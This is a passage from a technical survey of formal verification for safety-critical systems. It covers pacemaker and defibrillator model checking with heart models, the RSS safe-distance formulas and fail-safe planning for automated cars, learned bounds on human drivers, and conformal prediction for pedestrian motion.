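- H1 represents the heart as a network of nodes joined by paths that delay the signal. For a pacemaker with two leads, it can shrink to three nodes (the atrium, the atrioventricular node and the ventricle) and two paths.
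- H2 has the same three nodes but merges the late part of the recovery phase with the resting phase.
- H3 leaves out the atrioventricular node. A single path joins the atrium and the ventricle, and the model may either pass a signal on or block it.
- H4 has no path and is the random heart.

The relation that orders them is timed simulation. Model H′ simulates model H, written H ⪯ H′, if the two can start in corresponding states and H′ can always match what H does next. If H can wait for some length of time, so can H′, and if H can produce an event, H′ can produce the same one, and afterwards their states still correspond. The relation survives when both hearts are connected to the same pacemaker P:

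if H ⪯ H′, then H‖P ⪯ H′‖P,

where ‖ means that the two models run together. It follows that any requirement that holds in every run with H4 also holds in every run with H3, H2, H1 and H0. A violation does not carry over in this way, because the run that contains it may be one that the more detailed heart cannot produce.

Verification begins with the heart model H4 and ends there if the requirement holds. If UPPAAL returns a counterexample, the verifier tries to reproduce it in a more detailed heart model. If the detailed model cannot produce it, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier repeats the check with that model. Jiang and colleagues call a counterexample ambiguous if the detailed model can produce it but it fits two different medical conditions, only one of which is a fault of the pacemaker. In that case, the verifier again moves to a more detailed model. A counterexample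 that is neither spurious nor ambiguous is a potential bug.

In H4, UPPAAL found a counterexample in which paces and atrial beats alternate at the upper rate limit. It was ambiguous because, in H3, the same run could come from either a backward signal or an atrium beating fast by itself. Setting the shortest natural atrial interval in H3 to at least 400 milliseconds ruled out the fast atrium and left only the endless loop.

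When UPPAAL checked for fast pacing during supraventricular tachycardia using H3, it returned a spurious counterexample in which every rapid atrial beat travelled through the heart to the ventricle, without any pacing. This run cannot continue in H2, because the second beat reaches the atrioventricular node before the node has recovered. With H2, UPPAAL returned a run in which the pacemaker itself drives the ventricles too fast, which is the behaviour the check was meant to find.

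They also verified a remedy for the endless loop. After eight suspicious cycles, the pacemaker extends its atrial refractory period to 500 milliseconds for one beat, so the next backward signal does not trigger a pace. With this algorithm, H3 contained no endless loop, and both rate limits still held. The model uses a simpler algorithm than the device, though. The device compares each delay between a pace and the following atrial beat with an earlier measurement, allowing a difference of 32 milliseconds. UPPAAL cannot store past clock values, so the model checks whether the delay lies between 150 and 200 milliseconds.

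The 2012 proof covered only one setting of the timers, while the later study checked all 8,000 combinations a doctor can program. But people still had to simplify the heart models, choose among them and check the counterexamples by hand. No automated method existed for proving that one heart model simulates another. Jiang and colleagues wrote out the proof for H2 and H3 and said the other steps are similar.

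They conclude that the two rate limits hold for the real heart. For H4, this conclusion needs almost no assumptions about physiology, because the model allows every sequence of events. Results from H2 depend on assumptions about anatomy and recovery times, for example that signals between the atria and the ventricles pass through the atrioventricular node. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, which Yip, Andalam and colleagues (2016) describe in *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing*, an extra pathway bypasses that node. A proof that relies on the node to block fast beats does not apply to a patient with this condition.

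### When the requirement is wrong

Jiang and Mangharam later arranged the heart models in a tree. They started with separate models of 11 conditions, including normal rhythm, bradycardia and atrial fibrillation, and merged them step by step into one model that covers them all. The search for a counterexample starts with the most general models in which the requirement can be expressed, then traces each violation back to specific conditions so that physicians can judge it.

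They tried this on a requirement against fast pacing. If the atria beat by themselves every 300 to 1,000 milliseconds, ventricular paces must be at least 500 milliseconds apart. The most general model cannot express this requirement because it does not record whether an atrial beat arose by itself. The three models just below it can, and the pacemaker violated the requirement in all of them. Two of the detailed counterexamples they discuss were harmful. One was an endless loop, and the other was a very fast atrial rhythm that the pacemaker passed on to the ventricles.

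Violating the requirement was correct in a third case, where the patient's atria were beating fast and conduction to the ventricles was slow. If the atria beat every 450 milliseconds, for instance, a pacemaker that restores coordination between the atria and ventricles will also pace the ventricles every 450 milliseconds. Enforcing the requirement would have deprived this patient of a useful treatment. Designers could not have learned this from the general models, which do not distinguish the three conditions.

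### What event times leave out

Both rate limits apply to events inside the pacemaker. If the ventricular lead picks up something other than a heartbeat, the software still records a ventricular event and resets its timers. In a simulation by Jiang and Mangharam, a patient's heart beats slowly and passes no signals from the atria to the ventricles. The pacemaker paces the atrium, and 53 milliseconds later its ventricular lead picks up that pulse. The software treats it as a ventricular beat and cancels the ventricular pace, so the ventricles do not contract.

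This error is called crosstalk, and the proof of the lower limit does not rule it out. The random heart can produce a ventricular event at any time, so the proof already covers runs in which the pacemaker responds to the false signal. In those runs, every interval between recorded events is within the limit, but the patient may have no pulse. Making the ventricular lead less sensitive removed the problem in the simulation.

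In another simulation, the atrial lead has slipped into the right ventricle, so a pulse meant for the atrium triggers a ventricular beat. The ventricular lead then sometimes delivers a second pulse 110 milliseconds later, into tissue that is already active. Jiang and Mangharam think such faults should be tested for with more detailed heart models, because the timed automata do not represent their causes.

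Researchers disagree about how much electrical detail a heart model needs. Chen, Diciolla and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers over Hybrid Heart Models*, extended the pacemaker work with hearts whose voltage changes continuously. Jiang and colleagues objected that this makes the model much more complex and adds little, since a pacemaker senses only the timing of activity. Yip and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that the model's voltage signals bear little resemblance to real ones. They accept that event times may be enough for checking the software's logic, but testing a physical pacemaker requires realistic voltages because the device is designed to receive continuous signals from a real heart. *An intracardiac electrogram model to bridge virtual hearts and implantable cardiac devices* (2017) starts with a heart built from hybrid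 automata and adds signals from distant tissue and the voltage that lingers after a pace. The aim is to keep the model open to formal analysis.

The proof also does not cover the device's code, which runs to roughly 80,000 to 100,000 lines in pacemakers and defibrillators, according to Jiang and Mangharam. Their group built a tool that translates UPPAAL models into a form from which other software generates C code, and ran the resulting pacemaker program on a test board. This helps a manufacturer who starts from a verified model, but it does not verify the code in existing devices.

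### Defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator treats dangerously fast heart rhythms with rapid pulses or a strong electric shock. It must deliver a shock when a fast rhythm starts in the ventricles, where it can kill within seconds, but should usually withhold it when the rhythm comes from the atria. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Abbas, Jang and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which 46% to 62% of treatments were inappropriate, depending on the device and its settings. The device often cannot distinguish the two kinds of rhythm by the timing of electrical events alone, so it also analyses the shape of the electrical signal. The model of the heart therefore has to produce voltages, which timed automata cannot do.

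Abbas and colleagues modelled the heart as a flat grid of cells. Each cell is a hybrid automaton whose voltage follows linear equations and depends on its neighbours. A formula computes the signal at the electrodes from the voltages of all the cells. Other automata represent the detection methods common to the major manufacturers' devices.

For hybrid automata in general, no algorithm can decide whether an unsafe state is reachable. Abbas and colleagues proved that their closed loop belongs to a class called STORMED systems, whose infinitely many states fall into finitely many groups. States in the same group have matching options for what happens next, so a model checker can in principle examine the groups instead of the states. The proof relies on the defibrillator classifying each episode within a limited time, around 30 seconds. During that time the state always makes progress in one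 fixed direction and stays within bounds, so it cannot return to the same region infinitely often.

Abbas and colleagues proved that a finite check exists, but they did not use it to verify a defibrillator. Computing the exact groups may be impossible, so they also proved that an over-approximation from an existing tool still gives a finite model. A completed check would apply only to hearts that behave like the grid, with its linear equations and tissue conductivity values. If a device responds to the shape of the signal, verifying it again requires equations for the heart. Alur and colleagues suggested deriving such a model from an individual patient's data, which they considered a largely unexplored problem.

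Recent work has continued to develop both more realistic simulations and checkable models. *SimICD* (2025) connects detailed heart simulations to a virtual defibrillator based on Boston Scientific's latest manuals, and the simulated heart responds to the treatment. It can test several therapies on realistic episodes, but each run covers a single case. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes a language for timing requirements on signals that an algorithm can always check. Its example is a heart model with 33 nodes. A typical requirement is that the ventricles become active within a set time after the atria.

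## Assuming limits on what other road users will do

A pacemaker can keep its rate limits whatever the heart does, but a car cannot guarantee its safety if other traffic may do anything. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car on a wide motorway with other vehicles on every side. The car cannot ensure that no vehicle will hit it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying parked. They therefore require only that the car never cause an accident, and they let it assume that other road users stay within reasonable limits.

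They also rejected mileage as a way to show safety. They wanted less than one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that gives a precise meaning to the legal duty of care. It covers following distance, cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident when the car can do so without causing another.

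### The minimum following distance

Suppose a car travels at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f. RSS does not predict whether the driver in front will brake. It assumes only that she brakes no harder than some rate b_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may even accelerate at up to a rate a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The safe distance follows from the worst case:

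1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min to stop.
3. The front car, braking as hard as the assumption allows, travels v_f²/2b_max before it stops.
4. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap keeps shrinking once the two speeds are equal. It is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars stand still, so comparing the stopping positions is enough.

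The minimum distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if this is negative. If the front car is already standing still, the formula reduces to the stop-sign condition that Fulton and colleagues started from, with ρ in place of ε.

For example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 5, so it travels 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 = 111.35 metres before it stops. If the front car brakes at no more than 8, it travels at least 56.25 metres, so the gap must be at least 55.1 metres. The last column of the table shows how many cars an hour could pass in one lane if all of them were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap.

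| Assumed limit on the front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,500 |
| No limit | 111 | 930 |

The guarantee depends on the braking limit in the first column. If a car keeps a gap of 55.1 metres, the driver in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared, and the rear car does no more than RSS demands, it hits the stationary car at 10.6 metres per second, about 38 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot determine how well the front car's brakes work. Without an assumed limit, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which could differ between dry and icy roads and between human and automated drivers.

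### From one emergency to a whole journey

The formula covers a single emergency stop. To cover a whole journey, RSS adds a rule for the rear car when the gap becomes too small. For ρ seconds, the car may accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped, and it must not set off while the gap is too small.

The proof is by induction. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, because the gap must become unsafe before they touch. Once it becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and then the same argument applies again. The guarantee therefore holds indefinitely, provided that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than assumed.

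A car surrounded by others works out how each neighbour restricts its acceleration and obeys the strictest restriction. This works only because RSS assigns duties so that they don't conflict. If it also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, the second of three cars in a lane could have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS makes only the rear car responsible for keeping a safe distance, so the second car brakes for the first, and the third must already have left enough room.

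A similar formula covers sideways distance. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a situation between two vehicles counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short. A car alongside in the next lane therefore doesn't count as dangerous until it drifts closer. For two cars driving toward each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder.

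*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars following the rules for a single lane do not collide. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

### A neural network on the highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same prover to a case study from the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. The proof covers a single lane, so the network only chooses whether to brake, hold the speed or accelerate.

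They described the closed loop in differential dynamic logic, a language whose programs can contain both ODEs and free choices. If α is such a program and φ is a condition, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. Here φ requires the cars' positions to be at least one car length apart, and α repeats three steps any number of times:

1. The other car picks any acceleration between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration.
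2. The automated car's controller picks an acceleration. It does so at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
3. Both cars move according to x′ = v and v′ = a, without reversing or exceeding a top speed V.

The second step describes a family of controllers, called a control envelope. If the automated car is behind, the envelope permits any acceleration that leaves it room to stop even if the other car brakes as hard as it can. Otherwise the automated car must brake. If the automated car is in front, the danger is that the other car accelerates into it. To an observer moving at speed V, a car that accelerates to V appears to come to rest, so the calculation for the car behind also works here, with braking and acceleration exchanged.

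Proving something about a loop that can run forever requires an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the loop. When the automated car is behind, the invariant is essentially that it can still stop in time, allowing for the time since its last decision. KeYmaera X checked each of the two main proofs in about 15 seconds. The proofs hold for all permitted values of the constants and for trips of any length, as long as the car starts in a state from which it can avoid a crash.

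A network has this guarantee only if its choices stay inside the envelope. A monitor can check each choice during the drive and override the unsafe ones. Prebet and colleagues also tried to verify the network in advance, by checking that it makes a permitted choice in every state that satisfies the invariant. Their tool, NCubeV, either proves this or lists all the input regions where the network makes a choice that isn't permitted.

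### Where the simulator and the specification disagreed

The networks supplied with the case study were trained in a simulator, highway-env, that did not follow the written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator as supplied, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then brings the car to that target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore speeds up when it chooses to "brake", because its new target is 15. A proof about the specified actions does not apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that controls the acceleration directly. That network failed verification, as did a second one they later trained with an improved method.

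| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by NCubeV | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Resulting crashes in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Resulting crashes when the front car makes an emergency stop | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network could have avoided its crashes by braking in time, but it had not learned to. Prebet and colleagues traced this to further differences between the simulator and the specification. The simulated drivers follow a model designed for studying congestion and rarely brake hard. The simulated car always has its full braking power, although the specification allows for less. Training runs also seem to start from only a small part of the permitted states.

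They then ran 1,000 simulations from states in which the car could still avoid a crash. In each one, the front car made an emergency stop and the automated car had only its minimum braking power. The network crashed in 996 of the simulations. When a monitor overrode its unsafe choices, or a shield let it choose only among permitted ones, it never crashed.

For the second network, the researchers made other cars begin an emergency stop with a probability of 15% in every decision round. The network completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, so engineers who relied on testing might have accepted it, but NCubeV found thousands of unsafe regions. These results are compatible because, by the rule for independent samples, 1,000 safe runs show with 99% confidence only that at most about 0.5% of such runs are unsafe.

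In 221 of the second network's simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even with an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in small jumps instead of continuously. With finer jumps, these unavoidable crashes disappeared, but in almost all cases the crash that the network itself had caused remained. Prebet and colleagues treated the written model as correct throughout, but they note that in other projects the model may be wrong. Their case study came with a specification to settle such questions, which many projects lack.

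### Predicting every lawful movement

These proofs concern cars in one lane. At a junction, other vehicles may turn, pedestrians may step into the road, and a parked van may hide a cyclist. A group led by Matthias Althoff at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) handles such scenes with set-based prediction. The software computes every place each other road user could occupy in the next few seconds without breaking the laws of physics or the traffic rules. A planned path is safe if it never overlaps these areas.

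In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) compute reachable sets from several simple models, because an exact description of everything a driver may lawfully do would be too complicated. Each model allows every lawful movement and more, so every lawful movement lies inside each model's reachable set and inside the overlap of all the sets.

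With their default values, the prediction for a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second on a straight road with a 50 km/h limit looks like this after two seconds:

- At constant speed the vehicle would be 30 metres further on. It can accelerate by up to 8 metres per second squared in any direction, so it is somewhere in a disc of radius ½·8·2² = 16 metres around that point. The disc reaches 46 metres ahead.
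- Above 7 metres per second, limited engine power reduces the possible acceleration in inverse proportion to speed. The furthest reachable point is then 36.5 metres ahead.
- The model allows drivers to exceed the speed limit by 20%, but no more. This brings the furthest point down to 33 metres.
- Vehicles do not reverse, leave the road or use lanes meant for oncoming traffic. These rules cut off most of the disc's width.

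After two seconds, the vehicle is between 14 and 33 metres further along its side of the road. Other rules make the predicted area smaller, such as the rule that a driver who merges in front of the automated car must leave it a safe distance. Where the sensors' view ends, the software adds phantom road users, which may move at any permitted speed. If a real road user breaks an assumption, the software relaxes or drops the assumption for that road user only. According to *SPOT*, CommonRoad's web page for the group's prediction tool, the predicted area then grows and leaves the automated car less room to drive.

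### Keeping an escape manoeuvre ready

Predicted areas grow quickly, and a few seconds ahead they can cover the whole road. If the car had to verify its entire plan, it would often have to reject it. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore verify only as much of the plan as the car needs next:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a path based on what the other road users will probably do.
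2. The verifier finds the last point on this path from which the car can still escape, whatever lawful movements the others make.
3. It computes an escape manoeuvre from that point. The manoeuvre has to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
4. If this succeeds, the car may drive the verified part of the path. If a later attempt to verify a new plan fails, the car carries out the escape manoeuvre it already has.

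The car never begins a stretch of road without an escape manoeuvre, so the guarantee carries over from one planning cycle to the next, much as in the RSS proof. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how good the planner is. In one of 127 experiments with a BMW test car, the planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side towards a foam dummy vehicle. After seven seconds the escape manoeuvre took over, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested the method on critical scenes recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner ignored all other traffic.

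To find out how often the method would interfere with normal driving, Pek and Althoff recorded four trips by human drivers on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019. They then checked the drivers' inputs as if an automated planner had chosen them. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed and would have triggered an escape manoeuvre.

They examined each intervention by hand and judged about half justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the sensor data were too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road. Most of the unnecessary interventions occurred because the software did not yet take right of way into account. For instance, it allowed for the possibility that an oncoming car would turn left across the driver's path. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have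 slowed the car by 30%. These figures come from recordings, in which nobody reacts to the automated car's braking, so the effect on the traffic behind it remains unknown.

### A standard for reasonable assumptions

RSS and set-based prediction both need agreed assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. The engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of others that a developer's safety model has to consider. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions cover how vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users move. One aim of the standard was to avoid restricting automated cars unnecessarily.

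The IEEE working group on behavioural safety states that the standard does not guarantee that the overall system is safe, and that errors in perception and prediction are outside its scope, so a car that complies can still fail to detect a pedestrian. The group followed the standard with a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on deciding which assumptions apply in a given scene and choosing suitable values for them. A developer therefore knows to consider how hard the car in front may brake, but still has to justify setting that value to 8 instead of 10.

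### Wide limits and narrow limits

If the assumed limits are wide, the car may hardly be able to move, and if they are narrow, real people will break them. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes worst-case prediction in general as overly conservative and an obstacle to planning. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes the same criticism of RSS. The safe distance on an icy hill is so much longer than on a flat, dry road that few people would buy a car that always kept the longer distance.

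Road users break some of the assumed limits more often than others. In earlier studies, the Munich group's predictions contained the actual movements of all 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians in recorded data. During the four trips near Munich, Koschi and Althoff logged each time their software had to relax an assumption. Among about 91,000 observations of motor vehicles, the software relaxed the limit of 8 metres per second squared on acceleration and braking in 0.03%, and the assumption that vehicles stay within 20% over the speed limit in 0.21%. Pedestrians moved faster than the assumed 2 metres per second in 5.8% of about 15,700 observations.

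Most of the recorded violations came from sensor errors or gaps in the map, so the true rates are probably lower. But the four trips lasted only about an hour and a half in total, and emergency stops are rare, so it is hard to learn much from data like these about how hard drivers brake in an emergency, which the RSS distance depends on. The choice of limit also varies within the same group. In their driving experiments, Pek and Althoff assumed that vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s², although many cars can brake harder than that.

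Drivers break the rule on following distance much more often. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a safe-distance rule to 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public recordings. Just over half of the drivers kept to it strictly, and most of the others deviated only slightly, though some of the apparent violations were detection errors. An automated car cannot stop people from following it too closely. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for any resulting collision, but the automated car's passengers may still be hurt.

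Supporters of RSS answer that human drivers make assumptions too. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that people do not expect the car ahead to brake like a racing car, and proposes adjusting the parameters to the balance between safety and usefulness that each society accepts. *Vision Zero* (2019) presents a variant of RSS meant to eliminate accidents without reducing the flow of traffic. Its guarantee holds only if everyone complies, so it does not answer the objection about drivers who don't.

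*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* proposes dividing the conditions of use into narrow ranges and proving safety separately for each. A car could then follow others closely on a dry road and still be safe on ice, but it would have to detect reliably which range it is in.

The Munich group relies on the escape manoeuvre to make wide limits practical. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* reports no loss of driving performance in the group's simulations based on the Munich drives. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do in reality, but their own guarantee similarly covers only lawful behaviour. They consider it an advantage that, after a collision, they can show that someone else broke the traffic rules. That may settle who is liable, but it does not make the assumption of lawful behaviour true. Other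 researchers try to learn the limits from recordings of human drivers.

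## Learning limits on human drivers from recorded driving

A proof about an automated car rarely needs a full description of other drivers. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, give the example of two cars approaching the same crossing at right angles. Suppose both are 40 metres from a crossing that is 10 metres wide, and the automated car drives at a constant 15 metres per second. It leaves the crossing after 50/15 = 3.3 seconds. If the other car stays below 12 metres per second, it needs more than 40/12 = 3.3 seconds to arrive, so the two cannot collide. With distance D, width w, speed v for the automated car and speed u for the other car, the condition is

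(D + w)/v < D/u.

The only fact the proof needs about the other driver is an upper limit on her speed. Recordings of real drivers can help show whether that limit is realistic.

The limits in RSS and set-based prediction are mostly fixed numbers that people chose in advance. Chen and colleagues instead learn a reactive bound, which limits what the environment may do next based on the present state. For example, a driver who may well accelerate hard when 50 metres behind a merging car probably won't do so when 5 metres behind it. The bound is a function h of the state x and the other driver's action a, such as her acceleration. In state x, it allows the actions for which h(x, a) ≥ 0.

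### Recorded driving and invented violations

The method starts with a fixed controller, a precise requirement and a set of recordings. It relies on falsification, a search for one behaviour that violates the requirement.

1. The first bound contains only physical limits, such as the hardest acceleration a car can manage.
2. A falsification tool called S-TaLiRo tries many sequences of actions that the bound allows, using random sampling, and looks for one that makes the controller fail.
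3. If the tool finds no violation, the procedure ends.
4. If it finds one, the software cuts the run into snapshots, each consisting of a state and an action. Some of these become negative examples.
5. Snapshots from real driving serve as positive examples. A classifier fits a new bound that separates the two groups, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. It first converts each snapshot into p numbers, called features, written φ(x, a). It then chooses weights v and an offset c, so that

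h(x, a) = v·φ(x, a) + c.

An ordinary support vector machine tolerates some errors among both positive and negative examples. Chen and colleagues allow none among the positive examples, so every recorded action must lie inside the bound. Within that constraint, the boundary should lie close to the recorded actions and leave the negative examples as far outside as possible. If a recorded driver took an action that makes the controller fail, the bound must include that action, so the search can still find the violation.

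All the evidence about real drivers comes from the positive examples. A negative example shows that an action would defeat the controller, but not that drivers never take that action. Negative examples move the boundary away from dangerous actions that nobody happened to record. Chen and colleagues also choose the negative snapshots by an ad hoc rule, for instance by the car's position across the lane.

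### How often drivers may leave the bound

Suppose the N positive examples are independent samples from one distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that the probability of fitting a bound that wrongly excludes more than a fraction ε of new actions is at most

Σ C(N, j) · εʲ · (1 − ε)^(N−j), summed over j from 0 to p + 2,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of N. This is also the probability of getting at most p + 2 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The number of features matters because only a few samples, roughly as many as there are features, hold the boundary in place. If the boundary excluded too many actions, some of the other samples would almost certainly lie outside it.

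With 10 features, 3,000 samples and ε = 1%, the coin would land heads 30 times on average. The probability of 12 heads or fewer is about 1.6 in 10,000. An engineer can therefore be more than 99.9% confident that the bound contains at least 99% of actions, provided the actions come from the same distribution as the recordings. For 99% confidence, she would need about 2,300 samples, compared with 459 for a simple pass-or-fail test, because the samples are also used to set the bound.

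A single flat boundary may be too crude, so Chen and colleagues also combine several, but their guarantee is then much weaker. With three boundaries and the same 10 features and 3,000 samples, there could be a 30% chance that the bound excludes more than 10% of actions. At an error level of 1%, the formula gives no information.

The theorem also requires that the recordings not influence the fitting problem itself. Chen and colleagues point this out for a version that divides the state space into regions automatically, and they recommend using one batch of recordings to choose the regions and another to fit the bound. The main procedure has a similar weakness, because from the second round on, its negative examples come from searching inside a bound that already depends on the recordings. One remedy is to hold back some recordings until the end. If 459 independent snapshots from the held-back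 recordings all lie inside the final bound, the engineer can be 99% confident that the error rate is at most 1%, whatever procedure produced the bound.

### A lane change in front of a human driver

Chen and colleagues first tried the method on two simulated robots that had to stay within communication range. They knew the second robot's rule, which was to spiral towards the first one anticlockwise in the left half of the arena and clockwise in the right half. After five rounds, the search found no more violations. The learned bound put the dividing line between the halves at 0.003, very close to its true position at 0.

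The second study used real driving data. An automated car moves into a neighbouring lane where a human driver is approaching from behind. The state consists of the distances between the cars along and across the road, their difference in speed, and the automated car's heading. The automated car must never collide, must stay within the lanes and must finish the manoeuvre within a set time. Its controller repeatedly plans ahead, assuming that the other car's current acceleration will gradually fade. The positive examples came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a database with more than 50 million miles of everyday driving.

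With only physical limits on the human driver, the search found a violation in which she accelerated and blocked the lane change. After four rounds, the method had learned a state-dependent upper limit on her acceleration, and the search found no further violations. The procedure took about 30 seconds on average. Chen and colleagues then removed the collision-avoidance constraint from the controller, and the search found a collision, so the learned limit was not strict enough to make every controller pass.

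Chen and colleagues describe the original controller as verified, but its last test was a search that found no failures. Like a set of safe test drives, this is not a proof, which would have to cover every action that the bound allows. The bound has an explicit formula, so a tool that computes reachable sets could in principle use it to cover all of these actions.

### From single moments to whole drives

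The probability in the theorem applies to one snapshot, but a lane change consists of many. If the error rate is 1% and the manoeuvre lasts 100 time steps, the simplest bound on the total risk is the sum of the 100 rates, which is 100% and guarantees nothing. The true risk depends on how the errors cluster. A rate of 1% per snapshot could mean that one driver in a hundred stays outside the bound throughout, which makes the total risk 1%, or that every driver leaves it for one time step, which makes it 100%. Bringing the sum down to 1% would require a rate of 0.01% per snapshot, which takes about 300,000 independent samples at the same confidence. The safety argument no longer applies once a driver leaves the bound, although this does not necessarily cause a crash.

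Snapshots from the same drive are not independent. At ten snapshots a second, 3,000 of them cover only five minutes of driving, possibly by one person on one road. Taking one snapshot per encounter satisfies the independence assumption much better but discards most of the data.

The tolerated errors may also all occur in one kind of situation. Suppose one recorded merge in a thousand leaves a gap of only 5 metres, and the bound is wrong every time this happens. A new controller that always leaves 5-metre gaps when it merges would then meet drivers who break the bound in every merge.

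### Conformal prediction

Treating a whole trajectory as one sample avoids the problem of dependent snapshots. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error margins around predictions, makes this possible. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to the movements of pedestrians. They start with any program that predicts where people will go, such as a neural network, and set aside K recorded trajectories that played no part in training it. This is the calibration set. For each trajectory they measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position, then sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability δ, the margin is the error with rank

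k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than K, the margin is infinite.

Suppose the errors for nine pedestrians are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 metres. For δ = 20%, k is 8 and the margin is 0.9 metres. The error for a tenth pedestrian from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the ten, so the chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine is at least 80%. For δ = 10% the margin rises to 1.4 metres, and for δ = 5% it is infinite, because a finite margin at that level requires at least 19 trajectories.

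The argument does not require knowing how people move or how the predictor works. A poor predictor produces large errors and wide margins, but the guarantee still holds. The data only have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the old and new cases does not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable.

A car needs predictions for many time steps, so Lindemann and colleagues divide δ equally among them. For 20 steps and δ = 5%, the prediction error at each step may exceed its margin with a probability of at most 0.25%. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, the margin for each step is the fifth-largest error at that step. The planner keeps the car away from every predicted position by at least the required safety distance plus the margin. It makes a new plan at every step, and if it can always find one, the car keeps the required distance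 for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, the margins contained 498 of 500 new trajectories, more than the 475 needed to meet the 95% target. Lindemann and colleagues also tested a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs.

The CARLA test did not fully meet the theorem's conditions, so the proof does not strictly cover its result of one violation in 100 runs, though the result is encouraging. Each run had 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the permitted 5% chance of failure among only 30 because they had too few calibration trajectories. Over all 60 steps, the permitted chances add up to 10%. They also let the planner relax the distance requirement when it could not otherwise find a plan.

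Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, use real traffic and treat each entire drive as one sample. For each plan, they compare the predicted clearance to other road users with the actual clearance, and they take the largest overestimate in the drive as its score. Moments within the same drive can therefore depend on each other to any degree. They select 300 drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving. They use half for calibration and half for testing, with one four-second plan from each drive.

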